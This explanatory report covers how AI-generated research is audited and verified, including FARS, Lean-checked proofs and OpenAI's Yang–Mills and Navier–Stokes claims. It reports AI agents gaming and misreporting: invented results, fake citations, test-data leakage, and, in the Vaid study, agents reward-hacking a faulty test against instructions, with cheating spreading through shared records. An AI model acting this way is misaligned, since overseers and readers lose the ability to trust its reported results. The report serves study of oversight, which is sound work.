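Even the success is less convincing if Kosmos tried many genes. In the comparison, 39 of the 10,000 random genes (0.39%) gave results at least as strong as CDO1's. If Kosmos searched thousands of genes before settling on CDO1, it could easily have found one that strong by luck. The auditors used the same data as Kosmos, so their test cannot rule this out, but a test on new cell lines could.

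The most useful audit of 2026 covers nearly everything a system produced. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran their system for 417 hours, at a cost of about $186,000, until it had written 166 papers on machine learning. Experienced volunteers reviewed 140 of these with access to the code, logs and raw results. The average score was 3.2 on a ten-point scale where 6 is good enough for a leading conference. Sixteen papers reached 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with two or more reviewers reached 6.

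Reviewers reported breaches of research integrity in 39 of the 140 papers. The worst breaches included invented results, references to papers that do not exist, and descriptions of methods that the code did not implement. More often, the papers had too little evidence, and 93% of the reviews criticized the experiments.

If the developers had published only the best of these papers, they would have hidden most of the weak work and most of the integrity problems, and readers would have formed a much better opinion of FARS. Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a score of 0, but in only 2% of those that gave a 6. The audit has two weaknesses, which are that the volunteers chose which papers to review and that two of the named reviewers helped to build the system. But it shows readers how many papers the best ones came from, which few developers have disclosed.

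Numbers attributed to the wrong experiment or source may be a greater danger than invented ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) re-analysed 540 judgments of work by nine research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in its labelled sample appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment or source than the agent claimed. These errors are easy to miss because a search of the files will find the number.

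Auditors make mistakes too, particularly if they see only the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in AI-generated research. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The auditors were right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone, and 81.5% with the files from the research process. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts who checked claims from AI research reports without help were right only 60.8% of the time, although they were highly confident.

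A claim that an auditor cannot verify may still be true. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports on 172 records, from several research systems, that a first audit had failed to verify. A longer search found support for 113 of them and found that 34 had drifted from their evidence. So the error rate an audit reports is an estimate that depends on what the auditors could see and how long they looked.

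### When checkers share mistakes

Experts cannot read everything that AI systems write, so developers increasingly use other AI systems to check it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists using an AI auditor that could search the full record of a research project found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The auditor also helped uncover that the research system had gained access to its own test data while developing a model. Simply repeating the work would not reveal this kind of flaw, because a second run on the same test data would look just as impressive.

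AI reviewers can also outperform human ones at some tasks. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study of 82 papers from Nature journals, in which 45 scientists judged how many of a review's criticisms were correct, important and well supported. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review. But AI reviews varied less from one another than human ones. If they tend to miss the same problems, adding another AI review helps less than adding another human one might.

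Some AI reviewers are also too generous. When Tang and colleagues gave their papers to an AI reviewer, its average score was 5.0, compared with 3.2 from the human experts.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a study of answers about heart disease, gives a small piece of evidence about how far AI checkers' errors overlap. Experts reviewed 100 claims that one AI judge had accepted and found five errors. A second AI judge had rejected three of these, marked another as unverifiable and accepted the fifth. These figures probably overstate how well the second judge catches the first one's errors, because the experts deliberately included claims on which the judges disagreed. Experts found errors in 27.3% of the disputed claims and in 2.2% of those chosen at random, which suggests that human reviewers should look first where AI judges disagree.

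That only works if the judges reach their verdicts separately. AI agents that work in teams usually read one another's output, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how this can spread misconduct. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, each an instance of one of six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and would reject correct code. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

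In the first experiment, 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. That rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and fell to 4% among those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents learn how to pass the test from a cheat in the record, and learn from the word "accepted" that cheating is allowed.

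Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread from 30% of agents to 12% after three rounds.

Vaid's experiments do not show that all AI teams cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks were given a second problem, no agent cheated. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

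The result matters to readers of AI-generated science mainly because it shows that agreement among agents can be weak evidence. If 200 agents agree on a finding but all read the same record, their agreement may be closer to one independent confirmation than to 200, and an error they share can survive any number of their checks. A better check would use new data and a different method, and the checker would not see the first answer until it had reached its own.

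### Competent at what?

A good score shows competence at the tested task under the test conditions. In the third round of First Proof, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, which uses Astra along with other models, solved nine for $1,888. A company that advertised ProofCouncil's score but ran Astra alone would be overstating the competence its customers get. Test results are also harder to extend to ordinary use when models recognize that they are being tested.

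*Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) argues that we should judge a tool's reliability only for a stated purpose. Lee's main example is a set of models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi built to predict whether published studies would replicate, meaning that a new study would find the same result. The models learned from psychology studies that replication teams had labelled as successes or failures. In tests on psychology and economics studies, they were right 65% to 78% of the time.

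"Replicate" can mean several things. In the project that supplied the training data, the teams judged that 39% of the original results had replicated. When researchers combined the old and new data, 68% of the studies showed a significant effect in the original direction. The combined figure is more relevant to how much confidence a finding deserves, but the models were trained to predict the teams' judgments. Yang and colleagues nevertheless suggested that their models could improve confidence in findings.

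Lee uses the term "inference by false ascent" for redescribing a narrow measure as a general quality and then applying it to other narrow purposes that it does not fit. Calling a high score on First Proof "scientific ability" would be the same mistake.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds this idea into draft guidance that it issued in January 2025, on AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular context of use, and sets out seven steps for a company to follow:

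1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much influence the model has on the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
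7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants an AI model to decide which patients can go home after a dose of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. The decision would depend on the model alone, and a patient might die at home if it were wrong, so the company needs very strong evidence that the model is reliable. In another example, a model checks that a factory has filled vials to the right level. An error could still matter, but the company also measures a sample from each batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

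The framework has an obvious gap, since the company does most of the testing itself. But it makes the company say what the model is for before claiming that the model works. The FDA also expects companies to keep checking a model's performance after approval.

The guidance does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs. This is reasonable, because a drug has to pass clinical trials however it was discovered. The most advanced example is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test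 safety.

Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the kind of large trial regulators usually require before approving a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if things go well. The trial does not depend on the AI system's explanation of why the drug should work. But Insilico is paying for the trial, so readers will still want to know who controls and checks the data.

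A good result would justify trust in rentosertib, but we would learn much less from it about the system that designed the drug. Approval would be only one success, and to judge the system we would need to know how many of its other candidates failed.

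## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

A computer can check some AI-generated mathematics without a human referee or a second AI system. Software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. If an AI system doesn't fully justify the hardest step, as the systems in First Proof often didn't, Lean rejects the proof.

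Machine checking gives readers a reason for trust that doesn't depend on the AI system. If a company switched to a worse system, Lean would accept fewer of its proofs, but the ones it accepted would be just as sound. However, Lean checks only the statement written in its own language, not whether the English announcement describes that statement accurately.

Formal proofs used to be rare because writing them took so much work. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the process was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. He was struck that OpenAI published both a formal proof and a readable one when it announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AI systems now do much of the labour, but many AI-generated results still lack a formal proof. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports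 that, of the 719 manuscripts still public from a large batch OpenAI released in October 2026, fewer than half have a main result that Lean has checked.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both pieces of code. A check goes roughly like this:

1. An author defines the objects that the theorem is about. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library, and the author writes the rest.
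2. The author states the theorem in terms of those definitions.
3. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually with commands called tactics that fill in routine steps.
4. Lean expands this into a proof with every step explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic.
5. On request, Lean lists the axioms on which the theorem depends, meaning the assumptions that the author did not prove.

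The last step exposes shortcuts. An author can write the word "sorry" in place of a missing argument, but the gap will then appear in the list. A finished proof normally depends on no axioms beyond the three standard ones. A bug in the kernel could in principle let a bad proof through, so it helps that other people can repeat the check with an independently written kernel.

This procedure doesn't test whether the first two steps capture what the author meant. People therefore still have to judge whether the formal theorem matches the result the company announced, whether the readable paper gives the argument that Lean checked, and whether the paper credits the people whose ideas it uses.

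### A theorem weaker than its title

Suppose a company announces that its AI system has proved that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. (This is true, and Euclid knew it.) The company publishes this code, which Lean accepts:

```
theorem has_prime_factor (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p, 1 < p ∧ p ∣ n := ⟨n, h, dvd_refl n⟩
```

The first line assumes that n is a whole number greater than 1. The second line states that some number p is greater than 1 and divides n, and proves this by choosing p to be n itself. The proof is valid because every number divides itself. But the statement does not require p to be prime. If n is 6, the proof chooses 6, which is not prime. Lean does not check whether the name `has_prime_factor` matches the statement.

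A mathematician who read the statement could repair it by adding the condition that p is prime, and the proof above would then fail. But suppose the system had instead chosen the smallest divisor of n greater than 1. That number is always prime, because any smaller factor of it, other than 1, would also divide n. The original theorem would still have been too weak to support the announcement, even though the number the system chose would satisfy the added condition.

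A theorem's assumptions can also leave a gap. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, and Lean has checked every implication in it, with no step missing. But its formal library contains no Navier–Stokes object. The theorems are about sequences of numbers and functions of time, and the equations enter only through assumptions, some of which come from earlier literature. The paper discloses this, but someone who heard only that it was "verified in Lean" could easily misunderstand what was checked. The Next Web reports that the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics, think formal proofs too can mislead, because it is difficult to translate between a machine's version of a concept and a person's.

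Authors can make the translation easier to check. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using other programs to confirm that each proof matches its statement. This prevents an AI system from quietly replacing a hard statement with an easier one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that came with a list of its twelve main formal statements, so a reader could check the translation by reading those statements instead of 249 pages. The list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not begun.

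Even twelve statements can be hard to understand, because a short statement can rest on a long chain of definitions. For this reason, five eminent physicists needed about two weeks to decide what OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem meant.

### The Yang–Mills release

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians want a proof that the quantum version of the theory is well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for this proof together with a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

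On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had proved the existence of several quantum field theories. They included quantum chromodynamics, which describes quarks and the strong nuclear force, and what OpenAI called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The work also covered, as a subproblem, pure Yang–Mills theory, which has the force-carrying particles but no quarks. The model produced a readable Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, and OpenAI waited for the Lean version, which was finished on 16 October, before making the announcement.

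OpenAI called its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would help others understand them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it treated the three subjects differently. It published the mathematics for anyone to study. It also published the computer science and asked a group of experts to write explanations of it, but left the release of the physics to a committee.

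David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the committee, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. At first the members kept all the proof material private, including a readable proof of 1,147 pages. They wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

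On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on their progress in checking that the definitions and problem statement in the Lean code agreed with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version matched the informal one.

The committee members declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint reports that they had published the formal proof, about a million lines of code, but not the readable one, which they said "we do not claim to fully understand". That remark is less alarming than it sounds, because Lean had checked the argument. The committee had to understand the theorem, but it could know the theorem was true without following the proof.

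The result was nevertheless a clear case of what Heidari and Mohseni call a verified finding that is not yet understood. Some mathematicians strongly object to doing mathematics this way. Bañuelos reports that soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than twenty Fields Medalists signed a declaration expressing concern about solutions detached from human understanding.

On 25 November, the committee released everything else that OpenAI had given it. It marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems it knew of, and said the release was not an endorsement.

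### What the committee found

A computer can determine whether a formal proof is valid. Drawing on their check of the first submission, Douglas and colleagues write in their fourth statement, published with the full release, that the hard question for a problem like Yang–Mills is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory the model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Similarly, in the number theory example, the system had found a prime but had proved only that it was a divisor.

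The fourth statement does not give the technical details, but the general danger is that a proof could show that a theory meets the conditions physicists think any quantum field theory should meet, without showing that the theory is Yang–Mills. Many theories meet those conditions, including some in which the particles never interact.

So on 26 October the formal theorem alone did not justify OpenAI's announcement, even though the construction later passed the committee's tests. Someone who believed the announcement because "Lean has checked it" would have been right about pure Yang–Mills theory, but partly by luck. Only people who knew what the theorem ought to say could find the weakness, and running Lean again would not have revealed it.

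The committee concluded that a group like itself should hold material for a short, fixed period so that it can explain what the material does and does not establish when publishing it. It had not expected or asked for OpenAI's claim, and it wanted a policy it could apply to anyone who brought a claim. It pointed out that arXiv, the website where physicists and mathematicians post papers before journals publish them, holds submissions for a few days while moderators look at them, but it thought its own questions were harder and needed more time.

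### The case against early access

The day before OpenAI's announcement, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) advised companies against this kind of arrangement. AGMAI is a group of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent, unpaid group instead.

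SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that on 25 October AGMAI advised companies not to choose in advance which mathematicians will receive results and present them to everyone else, because this leads to unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. AGMAI preferred that companies deposit results in scientific repositories they don't control, which fits the broader disclosure rules in its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

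Unequal access is mainly a problem for other researchers, who cannot build on a proof they have not seen. Borrowed reputation matters more to the public. While the material was private, outsiders had little basis for judging the claim except that famous physicists were looking at it. The committee had not endorsed anything yet, but its members' names could still make the announcement more believable. This is cultivated trust, since it would have been just as strong if the proof had been bad.

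AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted the request the morning after the announcement. AGMAI expressed respect for the physicists on the committee, but argued that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proof, which was now finished, so AGMAI saw no scientific reason for further delay.

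The committee's later findings weaken this last argument, because they show that finishing the Lean proof left open the scientific question of whether the theorem was strong enough. But they do not show that this question had to be left to five people. Other specialists could also have read the formal statement and might have noticed the same weakness.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, also criticized the secrecy on his blog, in *Getting Access* and elsewhere. He pointed out that withholding the readable proof made little sense once the Lean code was public. Within hours, other groups had begun using AI agents to write their own readable accounts from the code.

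In the fourth statement, the committee's reply, Douglas and colleagues wrote that there were good arguments on both sides and that they had made a judgement call. They still thought checking before release was valuable, but they accepted that the group applying a policy of delay should not be the one to set it. They proposed an open discussion among physicists, preferably under a professional society, and promised that they would not delay any release before that discussion had taken place.

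This is a reasonable position, but the comparison with arXiv doesn't support what happened in October. When arXiv holds a paper, its moderators don't announce the paper's conclusions to the press. OpenAI's claim was public about two weeks before the Lean code and 30 days before the readable proof. During those first two weeks, newspapers could repeat the claim before any outside expert could examine the evidence. A short hold would be much easier to defend if the company also delayed its announcement.

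### What counts as existence?

Woit mainly objected that OpenAI had described its results misleadingly. The theory that OpenAI called a completion of the Standard Model lacks the Higgs field that the Standard Model needs to explain how particles get their masses. Woit therefore denied that the theory had anything to do with the Standard Model. The committee's acceptance in November covered only pure Yang–Mills theory, so it does not support OpenAI's description of the larger result.

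He also denied that the pure Yang–Mills proof solves half of the prize problem. He cited the official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. It specifically excludes "weak existence", proved by a compactness argument, unless the solver also uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms.

One can approximate the theory on a grid of points, then repeatedly make the grid finer and the region it covers larger. A compactness argument shows that some selection from this sequence of approximations approaches a limit. It does not show that there is only one limit, or what the limit is like. Similarly, the terms of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, stay within bounds, so a standard theorem guarantees that some selection of them converges. But the zeros converge to 0 and the ones converge to 1, and the theorem gives no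 reason to prefer either limit.

Woit thought OpenAI had given exactly the kind of existence proof that the description excludes, because the proof did not establish the mass gap or any comparable property. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the accompanying paper acknowledges that it proves neither the mass gap nor the uniqueness of the limit for an infinitely large region.

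Some evidence points the other way. Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Witten, sat on the committee that judged the first half of the problem solved. Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". He also belongs to AGMAI, so someone can admire the result and still object to how OpenAI released it. Jaffe's and Witten's opinions are good evidence of what they meant by the description, but Woit was relying on what they had published.

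The disagreement seems to be over the word "unless". The committee's stronger tests established enough about the limit to satisfy its members that it was Yang–Mills theory. Whether that is enough to avoid the exclusion depends on how much the official description requires, and the committee did not address this question in its fourth statement. The question cannot be checked in Lean either, because the description is written in English. A careful headline would have reported that AI had constructed a four-dimensional quantum Yang–Mills theory, and that experts disagreed about whether this met the terms of the prize.

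### Two proofs of one theorem

With Yang–Mills, the announcement did not match the theorem. The proof that Lean checked can also differ from the proof that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies such a difference in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

They begin by giving ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a proof that Lean accepted but that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean check as a check of the original argument would have concluded that a wrong proof was right.

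When developers ask an AI system to turn a readable proof into Lean, they usually count the job as done when Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. Lean does not compare this proof with the readable one. If the readable proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. The first concerns a lemma about solving a simple equation. The lemma limits how large the solution and its derivatives can be, given limits on the starting function. In the paper, limiting m derivatives of the solution requires limits on m + 4 derivatives of the starting function. The closest result in the Lean code requires m + 5, which makes it weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion.

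The second mismatch is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a substantially different argument. Neither bound can simply replace the other.

The study does not show that OpenAI's theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the readable proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

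That answer is plausible, but if it is right, Lean has checked one proof and people are reading another. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in her own work. If she can control only four extra derivatives, the paper's version would give her what she needs but the Lean version would not, so she has to check the paper's argument herself.

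Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which is the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in general, so no automatic translator can translate every possible text faithfully. The result is less discouraging for any particular paper, because its author can often remove an ambiguity by saying what she meant.

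Translating the Lean proof back into English, as the groups working from the Yang–Mills code tried to do, does not fully solve the problem either, because someone must still check that the new text matches the code. But the translation at least starts from the argument that Lean accepted. A company could also publish a table that links each lemma in its paper to the corresponding Lean theorem and notes any differences. Such a table would have made both mismatches easy to find.

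### Who did the work

Lean can trace which earlier theorems in its library a proof depends on, but it cannot detect that an idea came from somebody's paper. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work behind its construction. OpenAI had said that it would not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and had left the expert groups to make sure that people were credited for the ideas the models used. That is generous in one way, but it leaves outside experts to find omissions after the company has announced the result.

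An earlier OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages had a similar issue. According to Scientific American, experts who read it found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. OpenAI's press release had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Mathematicians also dispute the credit for the Navier–Stokes result.

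Failing to credit earlier work is unfair to the people who did it and gives the public a false picture of what the AI system can do. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that there had been no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity, and that ten Balabans could have finished it by the 1990s. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, similarly told Head Topics that the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line.

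Completing such a programme is a great achievement, but it is different from finding a strategy where none exists. Witten thinks the mass gap has no comparable starting point and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". A reader who didn't know about Balaban's work would have much less reason to expect the mass gap, the second half of the problem, to be harder for AI than the first half.

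## What must outsiders be able to inspect when a company owns the system?

Mathematicians could trace OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof back to Balaban because he had published his techniques decades earlier. But outsiders can see the prompts, failed attempts and training data only if the company allows it. The problem is worse in biology and medicine, because no program like Lean can certify the conclusion.

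Inspectability is the degree to which outsiders can examine the system, data, records and failures behind a result. A company can allow access to some of these and not others, and each kind of access exposes different errors.

### Six levels of access

Suppose a company reports that its AI system has found a blood protein that predicts which patients will respond to a cancer drug. If the company publishes only this result, other researchers can consider whether it is plausible, but they cannot tell whether it is a real discovery or the product of a programming error until they test it on their own patients, which may take years.

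Outsiders who have the data and code can rerun the analysis and may find a bug, an unsuitable statistical test or a figure in the paper that the code does not produce. But even if the code runs perfectly, the finding could still be a fluke, for example if the system tested 3,000 proteins and the company released the analysis of only one.

A provenance record would expose this, since it lets a reader trace a conclusion back through its analysis, data, prompts, model version and human decisions. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation that found four faults in two open-source research systems: favourable choices of test, overlap between training and test data, misused performance measures, and selection of results after the fact. The evaluators needed the logs and code to find these faults, all of which a reader of the finished papers could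 easily have missed. A record can still mislead if it leaves out early attempts, so Mo wants research software to log every step automatically. An agent's explanation of a step is weaker evidence than a log, because it may not reflect what produced the step.

Outsiders who can use the model can ask the question again, change details that should not matter and try cases the company did not choose. If the system names a different protein each time, they have good reason to doubt its first answer. But companies sometimes change their models without notice, as Mo points out, so outsiders may be testing a different version from the one that made the discovery.

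The model's internals are mainly its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can keep the version fixed, run it as often as they like and test which features of the data affect its answers. They might find that it relies on which hospital drew the blood. They will not get a full explanation of the answer, for the reasons Koskinen and Peters disagreed about. They also usually cannot work out from the weights what the training data contained.

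Outsiders with access to the training data can check whether it already contained the answer, whose work the system was trained on, and which kinds of patients were missing. However, nobody could read all of the data, and finding a paper in it does not prove that the model used that paper.

Few results require all six levels. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs only the formal proof. Someone checking the blood protein result would want the data, the code and the provenance record. If the company also claims that its system made the discovery unaided, the prompts and training data matter too.

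### AlphaFold 3

The best-known dispute over access is mostly over. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Instead of the code, the paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program that can't be run. Scientists could use the model on a website, but only a few times a day and only with a fixed list of small molecules, which ruled out many of the tests a drug designer would want. More than 1,000 scientists endorsed a letter of protest. DeepMind released the code that November and gave the model's weights to academics who applied and agreed not to use them commercially.

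Other groups have since built similar models, including Boltz-1 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which companies are also allowed to use. Outsiders have found weaknesses in AlphaFold 3. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures from a family of receptors that many drugs target. AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them. That error matters a great deal to drug designers, and people outside the company can find it by running the model and comparing its predictions with experimental structures.

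The next system was less open. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its new drug-design engine was far more accurate than AlphaFold 3, but it released neither the code nor the model, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

### What the mathematicians asked for

On 29 September 2026, AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, published a much more detailed list of what companies should disclose, after more than 600 people had answered its request for views. It first asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use, and its recommendations are for companies that do so anyway.

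AGMAI recommends the usual procedure of a preprint, peer review and talks if a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it. For proofs that nobody yet understands, it recommends the following.

| What the company should publish | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | Whether the result came from a product that others can use, and whether two results came from the same system |
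| The prompts | How much of the strategy people supplied |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | Where the main idea seems to have come from, and what the model tried first |
| The time taken and the estimated cost of computing | How much searching the result required, and who could afford to repeat it |
| How the company came to use AI on this problem | Whether a rumour or an expert's hint pointed the way |
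| For a large release, how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve | How often the system succeeds |
| The results themselves, in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Whether the text has changed since the announcement |

AGMAI also recommends that companies search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently. It recommends formalizing proofs as far as possible and suggests publishing data that links each readable proof to its formal version.

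Even partial disclosure can be useful. OpenAI published the amount of text its agents generated during the week of the Navier–Stokes effort, so Mint could report that the computing would have cost a customer $22.5 million. Few universities could afford to repeat the effort. But OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* also announced on 21 September that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model had attempted.

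In October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI also set out procedures for revising and citing them. This falls short of what AGMAI had recommended, because the owner of a GitHub repository can rewrite its history or delete it. Three of the manuscripts had disappeared by the time of Bañuelos's count. An independent archive would normally keep a permanent notice of any withdrawn paper.

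Most of AGMAI's items depend on the company's honesty. A company could leave out an embarrassing prompt, and has some freedom to decide which of its failures were on problems of "comparable difficulty". But an outsider who later saw the full logs could catch such omissions, and a false statement is riskier for a company than silence.

AGMAI's opening request is harder to assess. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring it. According to The Indian Express, AGMAI worries about a two-tier system in which companies advance faster than everyone else. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* states a related norm, that in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. A published proof can meet that norm even if the model that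 found it is secret. So the request is easier to justify as a matter of fairness among researchers than as a condition for believing a theorem. In medicine it would be stronger on both counts, because outsiders who cannot use a model lose one of their main ways of finding its errors.

### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

Three weeks before AGMAI's recommendations, a dispute arose over how a company had come to use AI on a mathematical problem. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using several AI tools to make progress towards the Navier–Stokes problem. They kept their drafts in one of these tools, OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

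Buckmaster made his concerns public on 8 September, hours before OpenAI announced its own solution. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI tackled the proof after learning that the two men were using a specific method on a related problem. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying that he asked OpenAI employees whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them, and that they told him it did not look up user data. He said he asked again about training and got no answer. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the two men's data and was not accusing anyone.

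OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents first solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents finished on 5 September. OpenAI says it realized only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It also says the proofs differ significantly.

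OpenAI's statements about user data changed within about a day. On 8 September it said it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next evening it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

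Both statements could be true, because the first covers two people, all of OpenAI's products and any period, while the second covers one person, one product and two months. But the company went from "unlikely" to "impossible" without publishing what it had checked in between. De-identification also does little to protect credit, because a draft without its author's name still contains the mathematics. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports that OpenAI by default trains on what individual customers type into ChatGPT and Codex, but not on business accounts, and that individuals can switch this off.

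Comparing the two sets of proofs cannot show whether the drafts had any influence. Buckmaster credits much of his success to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so any similarity might come from that earlier work. Differences would not rule out influence either.

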